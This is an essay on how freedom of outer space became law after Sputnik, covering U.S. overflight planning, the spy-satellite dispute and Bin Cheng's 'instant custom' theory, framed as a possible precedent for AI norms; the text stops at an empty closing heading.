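# Freedom of space after Sputnik and "instant custom" as precedents for AI norms

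## Background: airspace, outer space and how custom becomes law

Freedom of space is the rule that any state may put objects in orbit above other states' territory without their permission. It took shape in about ten years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and in January 1967 governments began signing a treaty under which outer space is free for all states to use. Lawyers still disagree about what turned the practice of orbiting above other states into law, and some writers on AI governance cite the episode as a precedent for how norms (shared standards of proper conduct, whether or not they are law) may form around a new technology.

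The outcome is surprising because by 1967 a satellite did not need the consent of the state below it, although an aircraft generally did.

### The rule for aircraft

In 1957 the law of the air rested on the Chicago Convention, signed in December 1944 and published in the United Nations treaty series as the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948). In Article 1 the parties recognised that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory". The wording includes states that were not parties, which suggests that the signatories thought they were acknowledging an existing rule rather than creating one.

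The need for permission follows from that sovereignty. Under Article 3, military, customs and police aircraft may not cross another party's territory without authorisation. Article 6 requires authorisation for scheduled airline services, and Article 8 requires it for pilotless aircraft. Article 5 makes an exception for civil aircraft on non-scheduled flights, which may cross, or stop for purposes such as refuelling, without asking first, though the state below may order them to land. The parties granted one another even this freedom by treaty.

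The Convention's rules for aircraft could apply to Sputnik only by analogy, because aircraft are held up by the air and satellites are not. Under that analogy, Sputnik would have needed permission on two grounds, since it belonged to a government and had no pilot. The parties had also not defined how high airspace extends. In 1957, a government objecting to a satellite could therefore have argued that its sovereignty had no upper limit, while one that wanted to launch could have replied that sovereignty ended somewhere below the orbit.

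States have still not agreed where airspace ends and outer space begins. The space lawyer Frans von der Dunk, in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, explains that the air thins gradually, with no clear physical boundary, and that scientists' proposals ranged from a few thousand metres to hundreds of thousands of miles. Coastal states once claimed the water within range of a cannon on the shore, but that method is hard to apply to space, because the equivalent for an object in orbit could be the ability to contact it by radio, to track it or to hit it. Von der Dunk sees some consensus building around 100 km. Abdul Koroma (2011), in *The Development of International Law and the Peaceful Uses for Outer Space*, a lecture he gave while a judge of the International Court of Justice, put the range at roughly 80 to 110 km. Satellites fly higher than that, so the missing boundary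 has mattered less than one might expect, and states have settled what law applies in orbit without it.

### How custom becomes law

International law has no legislature, and states bind themselves mainly by treaty and by custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Treaties go by several names, and "convention" typically means an agreement among many countries, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Customary international law is unwritten and binds states generally, including those that never signed anything. The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, describes it in Article 38(1)(b) as "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law".

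That phrase contains two requirements. First, there must be a general state practice, meaning what states do, say or leave undone on a matter. Second, states must accept that the law requires or permits the practice, an attitude lawyers call *opinio juris*. Practice alone is not enough. Governments regularly roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but this creates no legal rule because they do it as a courtesy and don't think the law obliges them to.

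The red carpet example comes from *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies and develops international law. The conclusions are guidance, not legislation. The Commission's *Identification of customary international law* records that the General Assembly took note of them in December 2018. Although they postdate Sputnik by sixty years, the Commission drew heavily on rulings of the International Court of Justice and its predecessor, some of them older than the space age. Its account is the best available standard for judging what happened in orbit.

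Practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though not universal. The Commission treats the practice of "specially affected" states as indispensable, meaning those most involved in an activity or most likely to be affected by the rule, and it warns that the term does not refer to powerful states. By that test, the states underneath a satellite matter as well as the two that could launch one. Other states must also know of the conduct, so a programme cannot build a custom while it is secret. The conduct must be that of states or, in some cases, international organisations, so a company's actions count only so far as governments endorse or react to them.

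Silence can be evidence of opinio juris, which matters a great deal for satellites. The International Law Commission treats silence as acceptance, or acquiescence, when a state knew or must have known of the conduct, had the time and ability to respond, and faced circumstances that called for a response, usually because the conduct affected its rights or interests. Failure to protest is the strongest evidence when another state's concrete action immediately harms those interests. If the silence has some other explanation, it may prove nothing about the law. In the notes to the yearbook edition of its text, the Commission (2018) quotes the *Lotus* judgment of 1927 on a similar point, that states had often refrained from prosecuting in certain cases, but this could show a custom only if they refrained because they felt a duty to.

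A state can exempt itself from an emerging rule if it objects clearly while the rule is forming, tells other states so and keeps objecting. A state that first objects after the rule has formed is still bound by it.

A customary rule needs no minimum period to form. The International Court held in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969 that the passage of only a short time is not in itself a bar to a new customary rule. The Commission agrees, but says that some time must pass for a practice to emerge and that "there is no such thing as 'instant custom'". The term "instant custom" goes back to a 1965 article by the lawyer Bin Cheng about the UN's resolutions on outer space.

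Resolutions of the General Assembly, the UN's plenary body, are normally recommendations. UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs, says they are not legally binding but notes that the space community has come to accept many of their provisions. According to the Commission, a resolution cannot create custom by itself, but it may be evidence of what states think the law is, or it may prompt a practice that later becomes custom. Its weight as evidence depends on its wording, the debates behind it and the degree of support.

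The Commission complicates Cheng's argument by listing states' conduct in connection with resolutions both as a form of practice and as evidence of opinio juris, so a single vote can bear on both elements. It still requires a separate inquiry into each, and it holds that a resolution is not evidence of custom where practice is absent or contradicts it.

### From Sputnik to the Outer Space Treaty

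The main dates are these.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1 |
| 13 December 1958 | The General Assembly sets up a temporary committee on the peaceful uses of outer space |
| 12 December 1959 | The Assembly creates a new committee with a different membership |
| 20 December 1961 | The Assembly adopts resolution 1721 A |
| 13 December 1963 | The Assembly adopts resolution 1962 |
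| 19 December 1966 | The Assembly approves the text of the Outer Space Treaty |
| 27 January 1967 | The treaty opens for signature in London, Moscow and Washington |
| 10 October 1967 | The treaty enters into force |

The Assembly's first resolution on space, in 1957, was about disarmament rather than overflight. As Koroma recounts, it called for a joint study of how to inspect launches so that objects sent through space would serve only peaceful and scientific purposes.

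From December 1958 to December 1959, the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite, took no part in the committee that was supposed to study the legal problems of spaceflight. Yuri Kolosov (1997) explains in *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* that the Soviet Union found the 1958 committee's composition unacceptable. It took part only after the Assembly changed the membership in 1959, giving socialist states 7 of the 24 seats.

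After that the Soviet Union took an active part in drafting. It submitted the first draft declaration of principles in June 1962, and the United Arab Republic, the United Kingdom and the United States followed with their own. In June 1966 the two superpowers put forward rival draft treaties within a day of each other. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered outer space as a whole, and the final treaty kept the wider scope. Kolosov, who taught at the Russian foreign ministry's university, gives Moscow generous credit, but the titles of the two drafts support his account of their scope. The Soviet government had disputed the legality of spy satellites until 1963, three years before it proposed this general treaty on the use of space.

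### What the resolutions and the treaty provide

Resolution 1721 A is the first part of the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961). In advisory language, the Assembly "commends to States for their guidance" two principles. The first is that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in outer space. The second is that every state may explore and use space and celestial bodies in keeping with international law, but no state may claim them as its own, because they are "not subject to national appropriation". In part B the Assembly called on launching states to report their launches promptly and asked the Secretary-General to keep a public registry of them. A public list makes it harder for a government to claim later that it did not know about a launch, though part B has no bearing on who may fly over whom.

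Resolution 1962 is longer and firmer. It is titled a declaration of legal principles, and in it the UN General Assembly (1963) "solemnly declares" that states "should be guided by" them. The second principle repeats that space is free for all states to explore and use, and adds "on a basis of equality". The third rules out national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Other principles require consultation before a potentially harmful experiment, make launching states liable for damage, and make states responsible for what their private operators do in space. The Soviet Union had wanted to keep private operators out altogether.

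The declaration's opening sentence uses "should", but many of the principles under it use "shall". The "shall" and the title support reading it as binding, but the "should" and its status as only an Assembly resolution count against that. Koroma concludes that the declaration did not establish binding norms and that people at the time regarded it as the basis for a later treaty. The Assembly's own conduct fits his reading. Kolosov notes that in a companion resolution, the Assembly recommended that states consider putting the principles into an international agreement, which would have had much less point if they were already law.

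UN records show that the Assembly adopted resolution 1721 A and the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963) without a vote, and later documents describe both as unanimous. This means that no state insisted on a vote, but it does not show whether each government thought it was stating law, endorsing a good idea or avoiding a quarrel.

The Outer Space Treaty removed the doubt for the states that joined it. Article I lets every state explore and use outer space "without discrimination of any kind", on an equal basis and in accordance with international law (United Nations, 2002). Article II repeats the 1963 declaration's ban on national appropriation almost word for word. The treaty also limits the freedom it grants. Article IV, for instance, bars the parties from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. By Koroma's count, 100 states had ratified the treaty by 2011.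 States outside it have the same freedom, and the same duty to tolerate satellites overhead, only if both are part of customary international law.

Neither the resolutions nor the treaty mentions overflight. The freedom to pass over another country follows from two provisions. Because the ban on appropriation prevents states from owning the region above their territory, they have no standing to refuse passage through it, and the right of free use covers the passage itself. Although the ban is a prohibition, freedom of space is a permissive rule, which leaves states free to do something rather than forbidding or requiring it.

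### Three claims about how the rule formed

Accounts of this decade often conflate three claims that need quite different evidence. The most familiar is that unopposed conduct made the rule, because Sputnik crossed dozens of countries and no government formally protested. This claim is largely historical and depends on what governments knew, what they did object to, and what they were trying to achieve, including President Eisenhower's interest in a precedent for overflight.

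Cheng argued that a customary rule can exist as soon as states clearly declare a shared opinio juris, even with no prior practice, an idea known as "instant custom". Whether the law permits this is a question of legal theory that the history of satellites alone cannot settle, because states might have had the power to make a rule by declaration in 1961 or 1963 without using it. Cheng concluded that the two resolutions had not created binding law.

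The claim about AI is that its norms will form in a similar way, with the early conduct of the leading powers setting the rules. This claim needs a further argument that AI is like spaceflight in the respects that mattered, even if unopposed conduct did make the rule for satellites or declared agreement could have made it.

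## The view that unopposed conduct made the rule

The best-known legal statement of this view is *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Lachs* (1969). The International Court of Justice was deciding whether a rule for dividing the continental shelf had become custom in about ten years, and Manfred Lachs cited satellites to show that custom can form that fast. He wrote that the first objects sent into space crossed other countries' airspace and then circled above them, "yet the launching States sought no permission, nor did the other States protest". In his account, this was how free movement in space became law.

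Lachs also described how such a rule begins. The states that start a practice need not believe that the law already covers it. They may act alone, in "the confident expectation that they will find acquiescence or be emulated", and a shared belief that the conduct is lawful develops later, as other states respond. Lachs devoted one paragraph of his opinion to satellites and gave no evidence of what governments had thought about them. But his description fits the American planning for the first satellites better than he probably knew, since most of the planning papers were still secret.

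### The American plan

In 1954 President Eisenhower asked a group of scientists, the Technological Capabilities Panel, how the United States could avoid a surprise attack. The Soviet Union was a closed country, and American officials knew little about its bombers and missiles. The panel reported in February 1955. According to *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (Hall 1992), the panel's intelligence section urged the government to build the U-2, a spy plane that would fly very high over Soviet territory. The section also recommended a small scientific satellite to establish "freedom of space" in international law for the military satellites that would come later.

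Eisenhower's staff turned the second recommendation into a draft policy, the National Security Council's *NSC 5520* (1955). *NSC 5520* estimated that a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds could be launched in 1957 or 1958 for about $20 million, and said it would provide "a test" of the principle of freedom of space. Preliminary studies had found no legal obstacle to a launch. The draft recommended launching the satellite under international auspices, such as the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a worldwide research programme from July 1957 to December 1958, to emphasise its peaceful purposes.

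The draft attached conditions to the use of the IGY. The most important one legally was that the United States do nothing to imply that it needed prior consent from any country under the orbit. Most governments would probably have agreed to let a ten-pound scientific instrument pass overhead, but asking them would have been evidence that a satellite needs permission, as an aircraft does. The Council endorsed the policy on 26 May 1955, and Eisenhower approved it the next day.

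At the Geneva summit in July, Eisenhower tried to get the same information by agreement. Under his "Open Skies" proposal, the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange maps of their military facilities and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected it. The proposal assumed that aircraft needed the consent of the state below, which is why a satellite that did not need consent would be so useful.

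About a week later, *Statement by James C. Hagerty, The White House, July 29, 1955* announced the satellite programme as an American contribution to the IGY. Other governments therefore had more than two years to object before any satellite flew. But Hall recounts that in 1956 the administration restrained its officials from discussing space flight in public, because it did not want to provoke an international debate over freedom of space.

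The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. It crossed national borders and, according to NASA, aroused no diplomatic protests. Four days later, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing the concept of freedom of international space. The Soviet Union was the country most likely to object to American satellites, and it had just flown its own over other countries without asking permission. Eisenhower then asked Quarles about a reconnaissance satellite.

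Quarles had proposed the 1955 policy, so he had an interest in seeing it vindicated. The government still acted as if other countries might protest. Hall writes that Quarles told Air Force officers that same month to stop considering satellites as carriers for nuclear weapons. In June 1958 the National Security Council called for a "political framework" that would present reconnaissance satellites in the most favourable light. In October the head of the Pentagon's research agency ordered the Air Force to stop calling its reconnaissance satellite a "weapon system", partly to blunt any diplomatic protest against using it in peacetime.

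### How much the precedent mattered to Washington

Walter McDougall and Stephen Ambrose, the historians who first argued for an overflight motive in the mid-1980s, worked from a censored copy of NSC 5520. The space historian Dwayne Day explains in The Space Review's *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy* that they guessed the link to intelligence lay in the deleted words. An uncensored copy released in 1996 confirmed their guess, recording the panel's view that "intelligence applications" justified starting a satellite programme at once.

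Day also traced the idea further back, to memos from September 1954 in the files of Richard Bissell, the CIA official who later ran the U-2 programme. In one, Day reports, Bissell drafted a message for the CIA's director to send to Eisenhower, arguing that a first launch in a peaceful setting would set an international precedent and make later launches easier. Day at first credited Bissell with inventing the concept, but withdrew the claim in *Bissell's people* because an Air Force officer on Bissell's staff, whose name is still unknown, had written the first memo. Day suspects that Bissell passed the idea to the Technological Capabilities Panel, but he has no document showing it.

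Other historians, including Kenneth Osgood and Michael Neufeld, have questioned how much overflight influenced particular decisions. Prestige was plainly a motive too. NSC 5520 predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whichever country launched first, and Bissell's draft put psychological and political advantage ahead of the precedent. McDougall speculated that the administration knowingly risked letting the Soviet Union go first, since a Soviet launch would also establish the principle. Few historians have accepted this, because there is little positive evidence for it.

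He also thought the government chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket over an Army missile because Vanguard looked more civilian. Minutes declassified later make that hard to believe. In August 1955 Quarles, the main advocate of the overflight plan, argued for putting the Navy's satellite on the Army's rocket and nearly got his way.

The papers show that the precedent mattered to people at the top of the government, but they don't show that it mattered most or decided which rocket to build. The plan explains why the United States was so careful not to ask permission. The gap in the papers is less of a problem for the legal question than it looks, because whether the tactic made law depended on how other governments responded, and one government's secret hopes cannot show what the others accepted.

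### The dispute over spy satellites

The Soviet response to the U-2 is a useful comparison. According to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*, American planners saw the aircraft as a stopgap even before it flew, because its flights would violate Soviet airspace and could count as acts of war. When the flights over the Soviet Union began in mid-1956, the Soviet military detected them immediately. Day writes that Moscow protested in secret because it did not want to reveal that it could not stop them. On 1 May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and made the affair public.

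So Moscow sometimes objected without protesting publicly. This is a reason for some caution about the silence over satellites, because an equally private complaint could have gone unnoticed for a while.

In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from Corona, a reconnaissance satellite that flew under the cover of a scientific programme. The Soviet Union did not shoot the satellite down, but this is weak evidence that it accepted the flight, since it had no weapon that could reach an orbiting satellite.

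The Soviet Union did object at the UN. In June 1962 it proposed a declaration of principles under which using satellites to gather intelligence on foreign territory would have been incompatible with humanity's aims in space. Soviet delegates pressed the complaint that year in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security. In December 1962 Senator Albert Gore replied for the United States that observing a country from space was as lawful as observing it from the high seas. The Soviet Union repeated its demand in a revised draft in April 1963.

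The Soviet Union objected to what some satellites did, not to where they flew. The same Soviet draft of 1962 declared outer space free for all states to explore and use. If the other states had accepted the whole draft, a weather satellite could have crossed any country without permission, while a camera satellite in the same orbit would have been unlawful. So accounts in which nobody contested freedom of space are right about passage but wrong about spying, the use American planners had cared about from the start.

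By the autumn of 1963 the Soviet Union had stopped insisting on its proposed ban, and the declaration that the Assembly adopted that December does not mention intelligence. The usual explanation is that the Soviet Union now had spy satellites of its own. This is plausible, but its first successful photographic satellite flew in April 1962, several weeks before it proposed the ban. If the satellites changed Soviet policy, they did so as the programme became regular and useful over the following year. Relations with Washington had also improved by then, and in August 1963 the two governments signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The evidence that either development changed Soviet policy is circumstantial.

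Day goes further and calls the Soviet protests "primarily bluster", arguing that Soviet leaders knew they had lost the right to shoot down American satellites by launching Sputnik. He cites no Soviet document for this. Even if he is right about their private view, customary law depends mainly on what governments tell one another, and for more than a year the Soviet government told others that this use of space was unacceptable.

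### What the silence was worth

The International Law Commission treats silence as acceptance only if states knew of the conduct, could react and had reason to. States knew about Sputnik because its launch was world news and amateurs could pick up its radio signal. They could also react, because any foreign ministry could have sent a note of protest, even though very few states could have interfered with a satellite.

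It is hard to say whether anything called for a reaction. Sputnik was a small metal ball that passed hundreds of kilometres overhead, did no damage and took nothing from the countries below. A government that believed its sovereignty had no upper limit would have needed to speak up to protect that claim, but an undecided government could reasonably wait, particularly once the UN had set up a committee to study the legal problems.

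That committee gave the best contemporary interpretation of the lack of objections, and the National Security Council's draft *U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (December 1959) quotes it. The committee found that countries throughout the world had acted during the IGY "and subsequently" on the premise that satellites were permitted to fly over any territory. It believed that with this practice "there may have been initiated the recognition or establishment of a generally accepted rule" that space is freely available to all on equal terms.

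This supports Lachs, because a UN body attributed a possible legal rule to practice within two years of Sputnik, before the Assembly had adopted any legal principles for space. But the committee was cautious. It wrote that a rule "may" have begun to form, and it noted that its mandate covered only peaceful uses. The Soviet Union, then one of only two countries launching satellites, had refused to take part in the committee's work.

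The National Security Council paper acknowledged that nobody had defined "peaceful" and recommended studying the phrase in order to define it in whatever way best served American interests. It added in a footnote that peaceful purposes did not necessarily exclude military applications. The committee's rule covered spy satellites only if "peaceful" meant non-aggressive rather than non-military. The dispute of 1962 was over much the same question.

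The drafters doubted that other states would stay silent about every use of space. Those states might accept some military satellites as peaceful, or tolerate them as "non-interfering", but "states will not willingly acquiesce in unrestricted use of outer space". The drafters also acknowledged that, as of December 1959, the United States had not recognised any upper limit to its own sovereignty. It had let Soviet satellites pass for two years and wanted the same freedom for its own, but it had not formally given up the claim that would have allowed it to object. This makes it harder to read the American silence over Sputnik as acceptance of a rule.

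A rival explanation for the early silence is that governments had consented only to scientific satellites, and only for the IGY. Scientists from more than sixty countries were taking part in the programme, its organisers had called for satellites in 1954, and both superpowers had announced in advance that they would launch them. On this reading, nobody protested because everyone had in effect been asked. NSC 5520 required that the United States stay free to continue outside the IGY if difficulties arose, apparently to guard against this problem. But the paper was secret, so its reservation could not affect what other governments thought they were accepting.

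Consent to the IGY explains the first fifteen months well. It explains the later period less well, because the programme ended in December 1958 but launches continued, and still no government demanded that its permission be sought. The committee reported in mid-1959, so its words "and subsequently" cover only a few months of this later practice. By the end of 1961 the practice had continued for three years after the programme ended, and consent to a temporary research programme explains little of that.

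The silence of 1957 can't be treated as acceptance of spy satellites, because governments that watched Sputnik pass had no camera to object to, and Corona's cover story later kept them from knowing about one for certain. The stronger evidence comes after 1963. By then governments knew broadly what the satellites were for, and the Soviet Union, one of the two leading space powers, had publicly called the practice unacceptable and then stopped objecting while the flights went on. Silence after an open dispute is much harder to attribute to ignorance or indifference. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, which included spy satellites. The evidence is still incomplete, because the United States did not officially admit to photographing other countries from orbit until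 1978, and secret practice counts for little in making custom.

Conduct alone can therefore explain a fairly narrow rule, that satellites may pass overhead if they do no harm, and this rule was well supported by 1961. It is hard to say how much broader a rule conduct alone would have produced, because from December 1961 governments were also adopting texts that called space free. Their later tolerance of satellites could reflect the practice, the texts or both.

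One group of states did eventually claim a right to be asked. In December 1976 several equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador and Indonesia, met in Bogotá and claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, stays over the same spot because it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. The countries argued that the orbit depends on the Earth's gravity and was therefore a natural resource of the countries underneath, not part of outer space. Their complaint had some practical force, because the orbit has limited room and richer countries were filling it. It concerned satellites that stay overhead permanently, unlike Sputnik.

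Other states rejected the claim. It came nineteen years after Sputnik and nine years after the Outer Space Treaty entered into force, too late to count as an objection to a rule still forming. Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists a segment of the geostationary orbit as part of the country, but satellite operators do not ask its permission to use it.

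## The view that declared agreement can make law at once

In 1961 and 1963, with satellites already passing overhead, governments declared in the General Assembly that space was free for all states to use. Bin Cheng's 1965 article, "United Nations Resolutions on Outer Space: 'Instant' International Customary Law?", argued that such a declaration could in principle make law by itself, but that these two had not.

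### Cheng's argument

Cheng accepted that the Assembly cannot legislate. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, where governments drafted the UN Charter, the Philippines had proposed giving it that power. *Some considerations regarding “‘Instant’ International Customary Law”, fifty years later* (Mejía-Lemos, 2015) cites an account in which no other state voted for the proposal. Any legal effect a resolution has must therefore come from the states that adopt it.

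Cheng next asked why international law binds states when no authority stands above them. As Nie and Yang (2012) summarise his answer in *Revisit the Concept of International Custom in International Space Law*, the law's force rests on states' consent, recognition or acquiescence, or on estoppel, the principle that a state may not go back on a position that others have relied on. Cheng found it hard to see why international law should not hold a group of states to a rule they regard as binding.

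Practice then serves as evidence of what governments believe the law to be. If governments always ask before flying over a neighbour, their requests are evidence that they think they need permission. If they have already declared that belief clearly, the requests only add to the evidence. Cheng concluded that custom "has in reality only one constitutive element, the opinio juris". In his view, practice may show that a rule exists and what it contains, but the rule can exist before anyone has acted on it.

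A traditional lawyer could agree that law rests on acceptance and still deny that declared agreement can make law at once. In the Statute's phrase "a general practice accepted as law", the practice is what states accept.

Cheng also argued that a few states, or even two, can share an opinio juris. This mattered for space because only two countries were launching satellites when the Assembly adopted the resolutions. He relied on the International Court's rulings in *Asylum* (1950) and *Right of Passage* (1960). Both rulings support custom among a few states, but only when it rests on practice. In *Asylum*, the Court rejected an alleged Latin American rule because governments' conduct was too contradictory to show a "constant and uniform usage".

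In *Right of Passage*, Portugal claimed a right to move troops and armed police across Indian territory. The Court found no such right, because Portugal's forces had needed authorisation to cross. Portugal argued that permission had always been granted, but this made no difference. Five years before the ruling, American planners had decided not to imply that a satellite needed anyone's consent, and the ruling suggests that their caution was legally sound.

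### The test for a resolution

Cheng thought a resolution could at most record a belief that its supporters already held. Other lawyers gave resolutions more legal force. The Nigerian jurist T. O. Elias, whom Nie and Yang quote, argued in 1972 that a unanimous resolution within the Assembly's competence binds every member. He thought a resolution passed on a divided vote should bind even the states that voted against it, on the democratic principle that the majority view prevails.

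Cheng set two conditions. UN members must share the belief that they are stating binding rules of international law, and the wording must identify those rules clearly and express that belief unequivocally. A text would fail if governments believed a principle was law but adopted it in advisory language, or if they used firm legal language without meaning to be bound by it.

In resolution 96(I) of 1946, the General Assembly affirmed that genocide is a crime under international law. Mejía-Lemos notes that Cheng classed this resolution as "law-finding". The United Nations commentary on the International Law Commission's conclusions cites it as an example of language that suggests an intention to declare existing custom. Cheng and the Commission therefore agree on the kind of wording that declares law, though the Commission would still want practice to confirm the declaration.

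The space resolutions, with their "guidance" and "should", look different. In neither text did the Assembly declare that states were bound.

Cheng also examined the delegates' statements. According to Nie and Yang, he found that the delegations of France, the United Arab Republic, Czechoslovakia and Australia regarded the principles more as recommendations than as binding rules. Other delegations subscribed to the principles, said they would "conscientiously respect" them, or were "prepared to respect" them. Cheng held that none of these phrases accepts a legal obligation. A government that says it intends to respect a principle is describing its policy, which it can change. It could bind itself by a unilateral act, but that would require a commitment, not just an expression of support.

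This reading is strict, since people also speak of respecting the law. But the second condition requires unequivocal wording, so the ambiguity counts against a binding rule. The test is harder to apply to freedom of space than to a duty such as paying for damage. A state that wants to launch a satellite needs only to believe that it is free to do so, while the states the satellite flies over must accept an obligation to let it pass. A promise to respect the principles does not clearly cover that obligation.

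Cheng concluded that neither resolution was legally binding, even on the states that had supported it. He also rejected a fallback argument from estoppel, because the language was too weak to stop members from later denying that the principles bound them. But he thought the ban on claiming celestial bodies "may in time" become custom if UN members, including both superpowers, upheld it. That is close to the ordinary account of custom, in which states first adopt a text and then act in line with it.

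Cheng still treated the resolutions as less than law thirty years later. In *The 1967 Space Treaty*, a speech for the Outer Space Treaty's anniversary, Cheng (1997) recalled the general relief that the superpowers had agreed to put the principles in a binding treaty "instead of just a General Assembly resolution".

Later summaries often omit this conclusion and cite Cheng as if he had found that the resolutions created instant custom. Nie and Yang report his finding accurately in their main text but call the same resolutions "real 'instant custom'" in a footnote. Cheng complained that many critics seemed never to have seen his article and ignored the question mark in its title, though he acknowledged that smaller law libraries did not always have the journal. Mejía-Lemos found a French reviewer who described the article as often cited and rarely read, and a book that credited it to someone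 else.

### Is practice dispensable?

Robert Jennings, a British judge of the International Court, called instant custom "the ultimate contradiction in terms". Cheng replied that the oxymoron is a recognised figure of speech and that lawyers readily accept phrases such as "maritime territory". His reply answers the objection to the name but leaves open whether a rule without practice is custom.

Mejía-Lemos argues that Cheng's theory was radical because it treated state practice as unnecessary, not because it let custom form quickly. Most lawyers accept that custom can form quickly. Mejía-Lemos finds that international courts and states do not support Cheng's claim about practice, and he cites rulings of the International Court of Justice from 1950 to 2012 that require both practice and its acceptance as law.

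In the 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a method of dividing the seabed, set out in a 1958 convention, had become custom and so bound West Germany, which had not ratified the convention. The Court held that custom can form quickly, but only through practice that is "extensive and virtually uniform", includes that of "states whose interests are specially affected", and shows a general recognition of a legal obligation. The majority found that the method did not meet this standard. Lachs agreed that custom can form quickly, but dissented because he thought this rule had become custom.

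Only two countries had launched their own satellites before France did so in 1965, and it is not obvious how their launches could count as extensive practice. According to a footnote in the United Nations commentary, a small number of active states may be enough if other states do not act because they accept the practice as law. For satellites, the practice would be extensive because many countries let them pass overhead.

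Nicaragua's case against the United States over the use of force, decided in 1986, tested Cheng's idea more directly. The two governments largely agreed on what the customary rule was, but the Court said that in customary law their shared view "is not enough" and that practice must confirm the rule. If clear opinio juris were sufficient, as Cheng believed, the Court would not have needed to look at practice, at least between those two states.

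The judgment's reasoning is closer to his view than its statement of principle is. The Court also said that states' consent to certain Assembly resolutions could be understood as accepting the rules declared in them. Some critics accused the Court of counting the resolutions twice, as practice and as opinio juris. Jennings, dissenting, wrote that even instant custom, "if there be such a thing", could hardly arise at the same moment as the text it developed from.

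The Commission rejects Cheng's theory outright. Its United Nations commentary calls a belief about the law without supporting practice "mere aspiration", and adds that states and courts have not adopted theories that leave out either practice or belief. This is awkward for Cheng, whose own premise is that international law rests on what states accept. If states accept that custom requires practice, then on his premise custom does require practice.

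Cheng could reply that the Commission was describing the attitudes of 2018, and that states remain free to accept something else. He also softened his position in later work, denying that he had done away with practice altogether when identifying rules and allowing that voting in the Assembly might itself be state practice. That brings him closer to the Commission, but he thought counting votes as practice made a resolution more politically compelling, and did not say it made the resolution law.

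### Who would be bound, and how soon

Other objections concern fairness. The legal scholar Michael Byers, whom Mejía-Lemos cites, argued that instant custom would deny states the chance to oppose a rule as it emerged. Lepard (2022), in *Customary International Law as a Dynamic Process*, explains that traditional lawyers see good reasons for making custom hard to create and change, so they see some value in its slowness.

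Cheng's first condition partly addresses this. A state that objects during the debate does not share the belief, so a declaration cannot be evidence that it does. The condition helps less with a state that agrees before it can see how the rule will disadvantage it. As Cheng pointed out in 1997, nobody had put a satellite in geostationary orbit when the Assembly declared space free in 1963. The equatorial countries that later claimed parts of that orbit were objecting to a use of space that did not exist in 1963.

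Another objection is that instant custom is an agreement under a different name. Robert Kolb, a Swiss international lawyer, observed that the less time a rule needs to form, the more it resembles an agreement. Treaties do not have to be written down, so states that declare a shared rule in the Assembly might be making an informal treaty. Some lawyers reply that delegates have no power to conclude treaties there, but Kolb thought international law was flexible enough to let delegates express their governments' will.

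Cheng wanted to call the result custom because he thought that treaties bind only their parties, while custom is general law. But his justification, that a rule binds states because they have accepted it, does not explain why the rule should bind a state that was absent or one that became independent the following year. This seems a more serious problem for his theory than how quickly the rule forms. Requiring state practice would not wholly solve it, since custom based on practice also binds new states that had no part in forming it.

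In 1997 Cheng drew three conditions for making a new rule from his study of space law: states must feel a need for it, the "dominant section" of international society with a special concern in the subject must have its due say, and the political climate must be favourable. He included the Court's "specially affected" states among those whose views must be given weight, but he also called it a truism that law represents the will of the dominant section of any society. The Commission, by contrast, does not read "specially affected" as a reference to power. Cheng's conditions are better read as a description of when rule-making succeeds than as a test of whether a rule exists.

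### What a resolution can do with practice

In conclusion 12, the International Law Commission accepts that a resolution can help a customary rule develop. According to the United Nations commentary, a resolution may prompt new practice, and it may also "crystallize" a rule that was already emerging, or give it a definite form.

Overflight fits that description. Satellites had been crossing borders for four years by December 1961, and a UN committee had already suggested that a rule might be forming. The Assembly's resolution then gave governments a common statement of it. On this account, the resolution's advisory wording is less of a problem than it was for Cheng, because the resolution does not have to establish the rule by itself. Governments would still have to show, by what they later said or tolerated, that they regarded passage as a right.

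Michael Scharf, an American international lawyer, takes a middle position. He uses the term "Grotian moment", after the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, for a time of fundamental change in which customary law forms unusually fast. He still requires both elements of custom, whereas instant custom, in his view, relies on Assembly resolutions alone. In Scharf (2013), *Outer Space Law*, a chapter of his book on such moments, the change is the American and Soviet ability to put satellites and people into orbit. Other chapters cover the Nuremberg trials, President Truman's 1945 claim to the continental shelf, NATO's intervention in 1999 and the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

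Scharf's position is closer to the Commission's than to Cheng's. The United Nations commentary also says, in a footnote, that custom has sometimes developed rapidly in space law. Scharf mainly adds a historical explanation, that governments respond within a few years when a new technology creates a problem existing rules do not answer. This is plausible for satellites. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular rule exists, because upheaval can also produce conduct that other states still consider illegal, and lawyers still argue about whether the 1999 intervention was legal.

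### Evidence that could decide between them

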